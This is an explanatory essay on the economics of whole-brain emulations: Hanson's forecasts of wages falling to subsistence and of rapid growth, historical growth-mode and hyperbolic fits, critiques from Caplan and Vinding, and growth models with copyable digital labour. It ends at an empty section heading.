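# Growth limits and self-improvement in economies of whole-brain emulations

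## What an economy of emulated minds would be

A whole-brain emulation is software that models one particular human brain in enough detail to behave as that brain would. In the standard account, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical report by Sandberg and Bostrom from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, engineers would scan a brain's structure, build a model from the scan and run the model on a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish this from simulation, which reproduces a system's outward behaviour but not the chain of cause and effect inside it. The resulting mind is also called an "emulation", or "em", and the human whose brain was scanned is the "original". No human emulation exists, and researchers have not yet finished emulating even a worm (Schons, *Building Brains on a Computer*, 2026).

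Economists have taken an interest in emulated minds because they could be copied. A firm that wants a second accountant today has to hire someone who took two decades to grow up and some years more to train, whereas an emulated accountant could be copied like any other file. The supply of workers would then depend on how fast factories could build computers, which has not been true of any past economy.

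### Copying a mind without understanding it

The economic version of this scenario goes back to *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994), an article in the magazine *Extropy*. Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, had by then spent nine years in artificial-intelligence research. He had come to suspect that designing a mind from scratch might be among the hardest design problems people ever take on, and he thought "uploads", his word for emulations, might offer a way around it.

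He compared emulating a brain to porting, which means moving existing software to a new kind of machine. A programmer can convert an old payroll program for a modern computer instruction by instruction, knowing what each instruction does but nothing about payroll. In the brain, the counterpart of an instruction is a small unit such as a synapse or a cell, which has a limited range of internal states and changes state according to the signals it receives. If scientists had a good enough model of every type of unit, and a map of how the units in one brain connect, they could rebuild that brain in software without knowing how it produces a thought.

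Sandberg and Bostrom treat this as a hypothesis, though an important one. They point out that knowing how a piece of cortex is wired and how it responds to signals is logically separate from knowing why it is wired that way.

### What has to be true

The scenario assumes that emulation works, that running an emulation is cheap enough for employers to find it worthwhile, and that emulations arrive before designed software can do all the work that people do.

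In the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) lists three technologies that emulation would require: fast parallel computers, scanners with fine spatial and chemical resolution, and models of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones.

The cost of running an emulation can only be estimated roughly. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, estimates that one emulation running at human speed would need around 20,000 high-end AI chips, or $40,000 an hour at current rental prices. A senior knowledge worker costs about $200 an hour. Computing prices would have to halve between seven and eight times before an employer had any reason to prefer the emulation.

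The assumption that emulations will arrive before AI of general human ability is now in serious doubt. Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, with an error of decades, but Schons expects such AI within twenty years and probably within ten. Hanson's fullest treatment of the subject, *The Age of Em* (2016), follows the scenario through work, cities, law and family life, and supposes that designed software will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. Hanson has also argued, in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, that emulations would matter even alongside capable software, because they would put human minds on the same fast-improving hardware.

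### Copying, speed and saved states

Suppose a contract lawyer becomes an emulation on Monday morning. By the afternoon there could be a thousand copies of her, each with her training, habits and memory of that morning. Their lives diverge from then on. Hanson calls all the copies descended from one original a clan. New copies don't need to be raised or trained, so the clan can grow as fast as factories can supply hardware, if someone will pay for it.

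Emulations can also run at different speeds. An emulation's speed-up is how many times faster than a human brain it runs, and its subjective time is clock time multiplied by the speed-up. At a speed-up of 16, an emulation lives through a year in a little over three weeks. Hanson assumes that the cost of running an emulation rises in proportion to its speed over a very wide range. If so, speed doesn't make labour cheaper, because one emulation at 16 times human speed costs as much per hour as sixteen at human speed and does the same number of hours of work. Speed does help with work that is hard to divide. In his 2012 talk, Hanson imagines a firm of 341 people in which every manager has four subordinates. The top three layers contain 21 managers, who spend most of their time in meetings. One manager running 21 times faster could do all 21 jobs and would have far fewer colleagues to meet.

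Finally, the state of an emulation is data, so it can be saved and restarted later. If a fire destroys the hardware, the emulation loses only what it has experienced since its last backup, and Hanson reckons that emulations could afford a backup every five subjective minutes. An employer could also save a worker at the peak of her abilities and restart from that copy when the original declines. Hanson suspects that minds become rigid with long experience and stop being competitive within a few subjective centuries.

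Together these properties allow an unusual working life. Hanson describes a plumber who splits into a thousand copies at the start of each day. Each copy does one two-hour job, and then all but one of them end. The survivor has the rest of the day free and remembers a life of leisure, yet the copies have together worked 2,000 hours that day, roughly what a full-time human worker does in a year. Hanson calls a short-lived copy made for a single task a "spur". In *The Age of Em* he expects spurs to do most of the work because they cut costs by a factor of two or three, although whatever they learn on the job is lost when they end.

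### Why wages fall while output rises

In his 1994 argument about wages, Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who has no feelings either way about whether more people like her should exist. When someone offers to pay for a copy of her, Hanson thinks she might plausibly agree if she expects the copy's life to be worth living. For her, that means its wages and any starting savings will cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, she can agree even to a copy that starts out in debt for its own hardware. She keeps agreeing until the wage for contract lawyers has dropped to her minimum. Even if most other lawyers find copying repellent, a few who reason as she does are enough to bring wages down to that level, provided they can't conspire to keep wages up, because each can supply as many workers as the market will take.

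As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the hardware, energy, cooling and communication for one emulation cost 1 unit an hour, and contract lawyers earn 10. A new copy then earns 9 units an hour more than it costs. Suppose also that the trade starts with 1,000 emulated lawyers and its offices and other equipment stay fixed, and that each fourfold increase in the number of emulated lawyers halves the value of an extra lawyer's hour.

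| Lawyers at work | Hourly wage | Surplus from one more copy | Total output per hour | Output after running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 20,000 | 19,000 |
| 4,000 | 5 | 4 | 40,000 | 36,000 |
| 16,000 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 80,000 | 64,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0 | 200,000 | 100,000 |

Copying stops at 100,000 lawyers, since one more would only just pay for itself. Each lawyer now earns a subsistence wage, which for an emulation just covers its hardware, energy, cooling and communication. The wage has fallen by 90%, while total output has risen tenfold. Half of that output goes to wages, which are spent entirely on running costs. The other half goes to the owners of the trade's offices and equipment, whose income has risen from 10,000 to 100,000 units an hour.

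So the effect on ordinary humans depends on what they own. A human lawyer whose only income is her earnings would be ruined, because she would have to charge as little as the copies do, while one with a decent share of other assets could stop working and still come out ahead. Hanson argued in 1994 that the gain in total wealth could leave almost everyone better off if people spread their assets widely or governments taxed emulations and compensated the losers. He added that political systems have often failed to arrange such bargains.

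Wages would settle somewhat above bare running costs. In Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans?*, Hanson adds a share of the cost of training, divided among all the trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the same type of job. The training share falls quickly as the number of copies grows. In the example above, ten years of training at 2,000 hours a year would cost 20,000 units of running time. Divided among 10,000 copies, that is 2 units each, or two hours' pay at subsistence. In the book, Hanson estimates that almost all wages would be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, once employers could choose among emulations of 1,000 different people and 1,000 useful tweaks (small adjustments to a mind that require no understanding of how the whole is organised).

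The argument is weakest in assuming that enough emulations would accept such terms. Hanson concedes that few of the people today who would make productive emulations would work for subsistence. He answers that the few who would accept are the ones who get copied, so they soon make up most of the population. That seems right, but it assumes that nobody restricts copying. A legal cap on copying would keep wages above cost. So would a clan with a skill no rival could match, if it limited its own numbers, and Hanson expects some clans to try. He said in 2012 that only "very draconian intervention globally" could prevent the fall in wages, but that is a judgement about politics that supply and demand can't settle.

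### Doubling times and three questions

Economists often compare very different growth rates by doubling time, the time total economic output takes to double. Hanson puts it at roughly 15 years for today's world economy, or a little under 5% growth a year. In an economy of emulations he thinks it could be a month, a week or less, and *The Age of Em* settles on a few weeks. An economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times larger after a year. Doubling every week would multiply it by 4.5 quadrillion, so growth would have to slow well before the year ended.

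Copying removes the shortage of workers, but every copy needs a computer, every computer needs power and cooling, and factories take time to build the equipment. The question is which of these constraints would limit growth, and when. Growth would also seem much slower to fast emulations than to humans. If output doubled every month, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through about 83 subjective years before output doubled.

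It is unclear whether emulations could improve themselves. If engineers can copy a brain without knowing how it is organised, as the porting argument holds, they still won't know how to reorganise it once they have copied it. For that reason Hanson treats an emulation in his early era as a sealed box that an employer either uses or doesn't. But an emulated brain is far easier to experiment on than a living one, since a researcher can alter a copy, watch what happens and start again from the same saved state. How much such experiments could improve emulations matters a good deal for growth, because better minds might find ways past limits that more minds of the same kind could not.

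If anyone can copy the best contract lawyer in the world, there is little demand for the second best, and Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Such competition might produce extreme specialists, a few versatile clans that work in every trade, or even what some writers call superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Competition would also affect the pace of self-improvement, since a clan that found a useful change to its own mind could keep it to itself or sell it.

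### Evidence about an economy that does not exist

Nobody can observe an economy of emulations or run a small one as a trial, so all the evidence is indirect. Economic history shows how fast output has grown and how abruptly the growth rate has changed, but it includes very few such changes to generalise from. Economists can model what follows if emulations can replace human workers, but the results depend on how completely they assume emulations can do so. Data on factories, chips and power stations are much more reliable, but they describe industries that people built and still run. Physics limits computing and communication, but those limits don't show how close to them an economy would get.

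The evidence on self-improvement consists of engineering arguments about what one could change in an emulated brain, and experiments on living brains and on models of small animals' nervous systems. The systems in these experiments are a long way from a working human emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom borrow a standard from the writer Nick Szabo, who held that anyone proposing an untested technology should list its untested assumptions and design experiments to check them. A scanning method can meet that standard, but it is much harder to think of an experiment that would check a forecast about wages.

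That leaves reasoning about markets and selection, which makes up most of *The Age of Em*. Hanson assumes cheap emulations, light regulation and competitive markets, then applies standard results from economics and other sciences. The economist Bryan Caplan objected on the economics site Econlib (2016) that the book's foundations needed far more defence than Hanson gave them. Caplan expects people to copy the most robot-like humans and treat them as slaves, and he reckons that if he is right, at least 90% of the book's details are wrong. His objection weakens Hanson's claims about friendship or politics more than the arithmetic of wages, because an owner of enslaved emulations would also keep adding copies as long as each one produced more than it cost to run.

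## What the history of economic growth suggests

Hanson's forecast that an economy of emulations would double within weeks rests partly on economic history. On his reading, people have changed how they make a living twice, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry, and each time output began to grow something like a hundred times faster. Another change of that size would cut today's doubling time of 15 years to a couple of months.

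### Fitting the past with a few growth modes

A growth mode is a long period in which output grows at a roughly constant exponential rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) tried to describe two million years of world output with a handful of growth modes. He took most of his 54 data points from the economic historian Brad De Long but replaced the oldest with newer population estimates based on genetic evidence.

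Hanson fitted the data in two ways. The first adds together several economies, each growing at its own constant rate. The slowest starts out largest, and a faster one that starts from almost nothing eventually overtakes it. The second lets the switch between modes of growth be sudden or gradual. If *x* is the output of the old mode and *y* the output of the new one, total output is (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). When *a* is 1, this is simple addition. A larger *a* makes the switch more abrupt, and an *a* near zero spreads it over a long time. His best fit had an *a* of 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. He suggests that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other grow.

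| | Simple sum | Adjustable changeover |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging: doubling time | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming: doubling time | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed mode: doubling time | 58 years | none |
| Industry: doubling time | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Implied next doubling time | about 3 weeks to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

Hanson prefers the second version, although the two fit the data about equally well. The 58-year mode in the first has no obvious counterpart in history, and he thinks it serves only to smooth out the industrial revolution.

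### From two jumps to a third

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that it will speed up growth by about as much as earlier modes did. In his preferred fit, farming cut the doubling time by a factor of 246 (from 224,000 years to 909), and industry cut it by a factor of 144 (from 909 years to 6.3). Dividing the current 6.3 years by these factors gives doubling times of 1.3 and 2.3 weeks for the next mode. Hanson also compares the foraging era with the earlier growth of animal brains, the largest of which doubled in size every 34 million years or so, and gets 2.1 weeks.

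The three answers agree closely, but only within that fit. The simple sum gives a range from about three weeks to four years, because the 58-year mode splits the industrial revolution into two much smaller jumps. Hanson (1998) gave the range as one month to four years in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list post from June of that year. In the abstract of the paper's final version, he claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

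Ten years later he gave a simpler account in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum. Output doubled about every 900 years under farming and doubles about every 15 years under industry, which is 60 times as fast. Farming economies grew about 250 times as fast as foraging ones. He concluded that a similar jump would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month, and repeated that range in *The Age of Em*.

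Dividing the 15-year doubling time Hanson quotes by 60 to 250 points to a new doubling time of about three weeks to three months, not roughly a week to a month. Getting the shorter range requires starting from the earlier paper's 6.3-year doubling time, which gives 9 to 38 days. But the world economy has not settled into doubling every 6.3 years. Hanson's preferred fit has industry reaching that pace only after a long changeover.

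Even that range is narrower than two past jumps can justify. If the size of each jump is a fresh draw from the same unknown distribution, as Hanson assumes, the next jump is equally likely to be the smallest, middle or largest of the three. It therefore has a one-in-three chance of falling between the first two. Counting the shift from brain growth to foraging as a third past jump raises the chance that the next one falls within the past range to one in two. These odds also assume that there will be another jump.

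Hanson's estimates of when the next growth mode might begin are even rougher. Output doubled about nine times under foraging and seven times under farming, and by 2008 it had doubled ten times under industry, so by that count the next mode is overdue. Brain size doubled 16 times before humans appeared, and if industry also lasts for 16 doublings, the next mode would begin by about 2075. Hanson expects the transition to be quick. If it were as gradual as the industrial revolution, relative to the growth rates involved, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

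### Why emulations are the candidate

These fits do not identify a cause. In the 1998 paper, Hanson suggests that a new mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, which would explain why nobody adopted it earlier. This does not tell us what the next mode would be.

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson argues that farming, mining, energy, transport and construction are each a small part of a rich economy, so even a spectacular advance in one of them would raise total output only a little. Advanced nanotechnology would make manufacturing equipment far cheaper, but manufacturing is less than 10% of American output. Wages, however, make up about two-thirds of all income in rich countries. Hanson concludes that the likeliest cause of a jump in growth is something that replaces human labour throughout the economy, and he thinks that copying brains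 is the best chance of doing that within a century.

This is a reasonable account of what a cause would have to be like, but it doesn't show that emulations would have the required effect. Any other technology that could do most human work would fit the pattern equally well.

### One accelerating curve

Other researchers see the same history as a single process in which growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger, rather than as a series of separate modes. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the economist David Roodman (2020) bases his model on a growth rate equal to *s* × *y*^*B*, where *y* is world output and *s* is a constant. Growth is exponential if *B* is zero and hyperbolic if *B* is above zero. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and output reaches infinity at a definite date.

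Roodman puts *B* at 0.55, using estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes about 68% as long. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. Starting from that pace, the next doubling would take 13 years and the one after that about 9, and output would become infinite within 41 years, by 2060. Roodman's full model, which uses all the historical data and allows for random shocks, gives a median date of 2047 for output becoming infinite.

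Output can't become infinite, and Roodman doesn't claim that it will. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it might speed up enormously or collapse. Dates projected from such curves have been unreliable. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population, which became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, but population growth has since slowed to about 1% a year. Extrapolating growth between the years 0 and 500 would have predicted infinite output between 1700 and 2000, according to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*.

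If the hyperbolic reading is right, Hanson's method can't be applied, because there are no distinct eras to compare and so no factor of 60 or 250 to use for the next one. The economy might double monthly at some point as growth accelerates, but there would be no reason to expect growth to stay at that rate.

Hanson's best hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004, while his preferred fit, a series of growth modes, had an average error of 1.7%. This favours growth modes less than it seems to, because his fit has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has no more than three. In the discussion of Ben Garfinkel's review *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman makes the related complaint that calling one fit better than another means little unless a model specifies how its errors should behave. But he also reports that output in 1820 was surprisingly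 high under his own model, and he accepts that growth may well have accelerated in episodes. He adds that Hanson's version has much the same implication as a hyperbola, since a series of ever-faster modes, each arriving sooner than the last, also goes to infinity.

### How much anyone knows about ancient output

Both readings depend on figures that become very uncertain before about 1800. Rome and ancient China took censuses, as Open Philanthropy notes, but nobody measured total output. De Long estimated it from population, using a rule that links a population's growth rate to consumption per person. For most of history, then, the output series largely reflects population figures combined with an assumption about living standards.

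Hanson has only two population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC, about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million by 750,000 BC. Errors in these estimates matter less than one might expect. If the population grew from 10,000 to 4 million by the start of farming, it doubled about every 230,000 years. If it had started at 100,000, the doubling time would be about 375,000 years, and the jump in growth rate with farming would be 1.6 times as large.

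The bigger worry is that growth may not have been steady. Two estimates can't show whether it was, and if it wasn't, foraging had no characteristic doubling time to compare with farming's. Garfinkel suspects that growth within each era was irregular, with only a rough upper limit on its speed, and that evolution and climate account for most of the changes in population before farming.

In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls the data on the early eras "pretty poor" and suggests testing his model against archaeological evidence instead. If foraging was a single mode that gave way smoothly to farming, there should have been no separate revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago, though many archaeologists once believed there was one. He cites evidence that hunters made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than researchers had thought, and a 20,000-year-old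 settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but we would also expect gradual change under Roodman's single curve, so they don't help to choose between the two models.

### Growth has been slowing

The best data cover the last few decades, and they fit neither model well. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* and a companion essay, the writer Magnus Vinding points out that the world economy grew by about 6% in 1965 but by only about 3% a year once it had doubled in size three times. Earlier in history, brief fluctuations aside, growth had sped up over three doublings. He thinks there is a real chance, though he doesn't say it is likely, that the highest growth rates in history are behind us.

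Vinding also observes that actual growth from 1980 to 2019 lies near the bottom of the range that Roodman's model predicts, and mostly moves lower in that range over time. This is a serious problem by Roodman's own standard, because he explains in his comments on Garfinkel's review that a sound model should miss high and low at random, and that a long run of misses on one side suggests that its structure is wrong.

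Hanson's preferred fit has a similar problem. When he refitted it using only data up to 1900, it forecast 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, well short of the actual 37-fold. The simple sum did much better, at 35-fold. The preferred fit also overestimates growth after 2000. Its published numbers imply that output grew about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but by Roodman's figures it only doubled.

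Most long-range forecasts predict that growth will decline further. In the countries with the most advanced technology, output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1900 with no sign of speeding up, according to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*. *Is Growth Additive* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) questions whether productivity grows exponentially, finding that it rises by roughly equal amounts rather than equal percentages. A gain of 2 points a year is 2% growth when productivity is at 100, but only 1% when it reaches 200. Professional forecasts also follow this additive pattern. However, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that the yearly gain increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930, so the pace can still change occasionally under this view.

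Recent growth trends are good evidence against growth exploding by itself, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if labour stopped being scarce. Part of the expected decline in growth comes from slowing population growth. Emulated workers could be copied, which would remove that cause, but others would remain. Vinding cites evidence that new ideas are getting harder to find, and he notes that electric motors already run at about 90% efficiency, so no number of extra engineers could make them ten times more efficient. He also allows that the present decline could be a lull before a new growth mode.

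### Caplan's bottlenecks

Bryan Caplan accepts emulations for the sake of argument, but in his review on Econlib he calls monthly doubling of the economy the book's "single craziest claim" and finds no appeal in the historical extrapolation. He expects hundreds of bottlenecks. Zoning rules alone might prevent such growth, key resources and good locations would run short, and any essential task that emulations did badly would fall to humans working at human speed. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. In *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, he grants that an emulation economy might grow "much faster" than ours, but by that he means a few extra percentage points a year.

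Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that the same argument would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. He expects regulation to delay the emulation economy too, and his book is about what happens afterwards. He also sees a strong motive to remove these obstacles, since the first city or nation to do so might quickly dominate the world. Caplan answered on Econlib (2016) that monthly doubling would mean overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks". He called one-in-a-million odds of such growth generous, given emulations, and predicted that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree with him.

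Hanson himself once made a similar case. In *Is a singularity just around the corner*, Hanson (1998) argued that production needs many things at once, including land, raw materials, energy, skilled labour and regulatory approval, and that whichever improves most slowly holds back the rest. He thought it unlikely that any single technology could quickly produce very fast growth, because it would have to make almost every kind of capital more productive. Emulations come closer to meeting that condition than most inventions, since nearly all production uses labour, but they would not directly relieve shortages of land or delays in regulatory approval.

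Hanson is more convincing on whether growth can jump at all. It has jumped at least once on any reading of the data, which is hard to reconcile with one-in-a-million odds. But the past jumps were slow by human standards. The change to farming took a few millennia and the change to industry a few centuries. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson stresses that each took less time than the economy had previously needed to double, and by that rule the next should take less than 15 years. The rule comes from the same two cases, and in both, people had many generations to rewrite their laws, move to new places and build what the new economy needed.

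History is a fair reason to take much faster growth seriously if a technology as broad as emulation arrives, but it is a poor guide to whether output would then double in a month, a year or five years. Support for the shorter doubling times has to come from evidence about how fast an economy can build computers, power stations and the machines that make them.

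## What economic models say when workers can be copied

In most models of growth, rich economies grow slowly because they cannot buy more workers. A firm can spend its profits on machines, but each extra machine adds less when there is no additional worker to run it. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economist Philip Trammell describes an economy with a fixed labour supply, whose output would level off even if it invested everything it made. To keep growing, the economy needs more people or better ways of using the people it has, both of which come slowly.

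Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) reviews the case for "explosive" growth, defined as 30% a year or more. It finds that in a standard model where people produce both goods and ideas, the economy's long-run growth is only about one and a half times as fast as population growth. Labour is the one major input that an economy can't expand by reinvesting its output. Emulation would change that, because a firm could add workers by buying hardware.

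Economists built most recent models with AI in mind. The equations also apply to emulations, because they depend on only two facts about a worker: what the worker can do and how much capital it takes to add another. But emulations would cost a different amount from AI systems and might earn and spend money as people do, so some conclusions carry over better than others.

### When capital can buy labour

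Suppose that output, *Y*, depends on technology (*A*), equipment (*K*), the number of workers (*L*) and something nobody can make more of (*N*), such as land or raw energy:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*a* × *L*^*b* × *N*^*c*

The exponents *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. In a competitive market, each exponent equals the share of income that goes to the owners of that input.

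Now let all the workers be emulations, each needing hardware that costs *p*. If the economy has total capital *T* and puts a fraction *z* of it into hardware, it has *zT*/*p* workers and (1 − *z*)*T* of other equipment. Substituting these into the first equation gives:

*Y* = *A* × ((1 − *z*)*T*)^*a* × (*zT*/*p*)^*b* × *N*^*c*

*T* now appears twice, once with exponent *a* and once with exponent *b*. If technology, the price of hardware, the split and the supply of land stay the same, output depends only on *T*^(*a* + *b*), which is *T*^(1 − *c*). Labour no longer sets a limit of its own, so only the fixed factor can hold growth back, and its share of income determines how strongly.

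If that share is zero, output is proportional to capital. The ten-thousandth data centre adds as much as the first, so the return on capital never falls. The economy then grows at a steady rate equal to the fraction of output saved times the return on capital, minus the rate at which capital wears out. An economy that saves 20% of its output and earns 40% a year on its capital grows by 8% a year before subtracting wear.

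If natural resources receive a 0.1 share of output, the return on capital falls slowly as capital accumulates. A tenfold rise in capital lowers the return by about a fifth (10^(−0.1) ≈ 0.79), and capital must grow about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, to halve it. Trammell thinks natural resources slow growth only weakly because a small share of output currently pays for them.

He adds that this holds only while the economy is not too far from its present state, and an economy of emulations would soon be far from it. The formula assumes that land keeps the same share of income however scarce it becomes. If firms can't easily do without land, its share will rise as it runs short, and growth will slow much more sharply. Erdil and Besiroglu note that people have built on only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. That leaves room for only about six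 doublings, so an economy that doubled every month and needed land in proportion to its output would use all the habitable land in half a year.

### How cheap an emulated worker would have to be

Erdil and Besiroglu put numbers into a version of this model with no fixed factor, no technical progress and a labour share of 0.7. They find that growth exceeds 30% a year if the hardware for one digital worker costs less than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the fraction of output saved. With 20% saved, the limit is about $15,000. That was roughly the 2023 price of hardware that performs 10^15 operations a second, their central estimate for the human brain. If the brain performs ten times as many, they consider explosive growth unlikely at those prices.

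Their estimate is for software that does as much useful work as a brain. An emulation has to model the brain's cells and connections, which could take far more computing. The 20,000 chips in the LessWrong memo's estimate would cost $600 million per emulation at the $30,000 a chip that Erdil and Besiroglu quote, or 40,000 times too much. Computing prices would have to halve about 15 times, which would take nearly 40 years if they halved every two and a half years, the rate Erdil and Besiroglu cite.

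By the memo's figures, employers would start to prefer emulations for senior jobs after only seven or eight halvings. Emulations could then work in the best-paid professions for almost two decades without bringing growth anywhere near 30%. Cheaper ways of modelling neurons would shorten both waits.

The model also assumes that workers need very little equipment. It grows fastest when 70% of investment goes into digital workers and 30% into everything else, so a worker who runs on $15,000 of hardware has about $6,400 of other equipment. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for the United States imply $424,000 of capital per worker today. An emulated lawyer might need little more than a share of an office network, but a steel mill needs far more than $6,400 of equipment per worker.

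### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

In the model from Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which Erdil and Besiroglu date to 2001, growth comes mainly from falling computer prices. Hanson names uploading as one possible route to machine intelligence, so the model covers emulations.

Hanson writes output as *A* × *L*^α × *K*^β × *M*^γ, where *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital, including education. Labour, *L*, is the number of human workers plus the number of machines that can fully replace one. He sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. These add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by about 70%. He chose such strongly diminishing returns to keep his estimates conservative. He also assumes that population grows by 1.5% a year, that general technology improves by 1% a year and that computer prices halve every two years.

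At first, computers are expensive and do only the few jobs that suit them best. Their work makes the remaining human work more valuable, so machines complement people and wages rise with output per head. As computer prices fall, a machine doing a human's job eventually earns as much for its owner as an ordinary computer. Investors then buy machine workers until both kinds of computer earn the same return. From then on, labour is another use for computers, and its exponent of 0.25 applies to machines instead of humans.

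This model's steady growth rate is a fraction. The numerator is the sum of the growth rate of general technology, the human exponent times population growth, and the computer exponent times the rate at which computer prices fall (about 35% a year, compounded continuously). The denominator is 1 minus the sum of the exponents for capital and computers.

| | Before machine workers | After |
|---|---|---|
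| Exponent for human labour | 0.25 | 0 |
| Exponent for computers | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Top of the fraction | 2.1% | 10.4% |
| Bottom of the fraction | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Growth per year | 4.3% | 45% |
| Doubling time | 16 years | 18 months |
| Wages | rise 2.8% a year | halve every two years |

The numerator of the growth-rate formula grows fivefold because the fast improvement of computers now has much more weight. The denominator halves because the economy can now buy more of its inputs with its own output. Together, these changes make growth ten times as fast.

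Wages fall because the number of machine workers grows by about 80% a year on these assumptions, faster than output. Output per worker halves every two years, while total output grows rapidly. Economic growth here is mostly population growth, as it was for most of history before industry. If humans keep a constant fraction of the capital, their income per head rises almost as fast as the whole economy.

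Hanson also varies the model's assumptions. If customers insist on humans for some jobs, so that the human exponent falls only to 0.05, output doubles every 27 months and human wages rise with it. If the three exponents are a fifth larger, output doubles in less than six months.

In the most dramatic variation, technology improves with accumulated production. Cutting the human exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 then shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. Hanson sets this version aside to stay conservative, but US history is a better reason to distrust it. Labour's share of private business income fell from 65% in 1950 to 58% in 2023, according to figures used in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). Growth did not take off, even though this fall was proportionally much larger than the cut in the exponent.

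In a further version, Hanson lets machines take over jobs gradually, starting where the human advantage is smallest. Machines could go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in as little as four years. This version suits AI that improves step by step. The simpler model, with its sudden switch, better describes emulations, because an emulation would be as good as its original at every desk job from its first day. Their price would delay their use, and they would probably start in the jobs that pay most.

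An 18-month doubling time would be extraordinary, but it is much longer than the few weeks Hanson forecasts in *The Age of Em*. The model could be wrong in either direction. It assumes that computer prices fall at the same rate however fast the economy grows, which probably understates growth. But it also assumes that firms can build new capital instantly and that capital never wears out. These assumptions would tend to overstate growth, and they matter a great deal when the economy is supposed to double within months.

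### Wages below what a human can live on

Economists have recently returned to the question of how far wages could fall, this time because of AI. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, estimates a one in three chance that within 20 years human wages will drop below what a person needs to survive, and a two in three chance that they will within 100.

In the short run, he argues, firms might add digital workers much faster than railways or factories, so each worker would have less capital to work with. Innovation could outweigh this for many years, and he thinks wages may well rise at first. But innovation can't continue at the same rate forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, he argues, more workers have to share the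 same land and energy, and wages fall to the cost of running the cheapest worker.

People often reply that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning some job where they give up the least by working. Barnett accepts this but points out that it guarantees only that humans will benefit from trade, not that their best available job will pay for food.

Trammell is less sure that wages must fall. If doubling all inputs doubles output, adding robots is like adding people and then building enough equipment for them, which leaves wages unchanged. Wages could even rise if robots took a lot of capital to make compared with the tools workers use, because the extra output would then pay for more tools per worker. He finds that wages reliably fall only if robots are near-perfect substitutes for people and a shortage of something like land also makes each additional worker less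 productive.

In a model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers wages instead of raising them when the elasticity of substitution is above a threshold. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and the threshold is 3 if capital's share of income is a third. Emulations would be close substitutes for human workers. An emulated accountant and her original, for example, would be almost interchangeable at desk work, so the elasticity between them would be far higher than 3.

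Restrepo (2025) concludes in *We Won't be Missed* that once computers can do all valuable work, wages approach the cost of the computing needed to reproduce what the human does. Trammell's optimistic case requires this cost to stay high, but in Hanson's model it halves every two years, and human wages fall with it.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the cheap hardware that makes growth fast also keeps human wages low. A digital worker's wage has to cover the going return on its hardware, which equals the growth rate divided by the fraction of output saved. With 30% annual growth and 20% of output saved, the return is 150%, so a worker who runs on $15,000 of hardware earns $22,500 a year. For output to double every month through cheaper hardware alone, the hardware cost per worker would have to fall to about $130. The wage would then be around $5,400 a year, which few humans in a rich country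 could live on.

The exception is work that customers want a human to do. Wages rise in Hanson's variation with human-only jobs. Restrepo accepts that people might keep some tasks that growth doesn't depend on, but he still expects labour's share of total income to approach zero.

### Tasks that stay slow

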